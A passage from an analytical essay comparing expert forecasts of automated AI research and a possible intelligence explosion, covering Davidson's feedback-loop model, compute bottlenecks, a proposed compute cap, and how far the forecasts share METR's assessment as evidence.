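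Patel makes a similar assumption when he expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does the research, the weaknesses of today's AI, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear quickly.

Erdil says he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano about how far AI could improve itself with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed outside data. They think it could improve by many orders of magnitude before the gains ran out. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. For 2027, he still expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game shop, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

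His two forecasts describe either an early explosion or a long wait. If an explosion would soon bring full automation, they imply about a 20% chance of full automation before 2029, 30% between 2029 and 2040, and 50% later. He has also moved towards earlier dates since a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when he expected the full automation of remote work to take about 30 years. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* lists slow progress in agency, common sense and physical tasks among his reasons for long timelines. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, but physical work remains a plausible reason for delay.

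Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shows most clearly that someone can accept METR's finding and still doubt an explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three links:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour produces more research in total, unless computing power holds it back.
3. More research produces more capable AI.

METR's assessment convinced him that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He now considers the first link much stronger, the second somewhat stronger and the third a little stronger. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration later, and that it "could go either way".

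Davidson rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labour achieves little without extra compute, because progress doubled while only labour accelerated. But Tadepalli says Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more compute, and if so, the doubling doesn't rule that view out. Davidson expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion.

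The AI Futures Project also thinks compute matters. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the explosion by a year. An example company in their proposal starts at 64%, so cutting its share by about three quarters would produce only a one-year delay. Someone who thinks compute is the main limit on research would expect a much longer delay.

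### Forecasts that share their evidence

The November forecasts are far from independent, although they look like agreement among many experts. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment the single biggest source of their update. Cotra's argument is based on it, Davidson's post responds to it, and Patel lists it first among his evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The forecasters also have ties to one another. Cotra works at METR and thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. Patel thanks Larsen, and one of the AI Futures Project's methods is a simple model by Davidson.

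So if METR has overestimated the speed-up, all these forecasts are wrong in the same direction. If the speed-up was 1.3 times, the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's 80% share would have made progress $1.3^{0.8}$, or about 1.23, times as fast. That is no more than Greenblatt had expected, so forecasters would have had little reason to revise their forecasts.

Mowshowitz made only minor changes after the assessment, because he had already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their pace. He thinks most of the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He argues that past observations are noisy and that small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to very different dates.

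Clark's forecast is the most useful check on the others because he made it six months before METR's assessment. But he relied partly on METR's time horizons and cited Cotra's guess that they would reach about 100 hours by the end of the year, which now looks too high.
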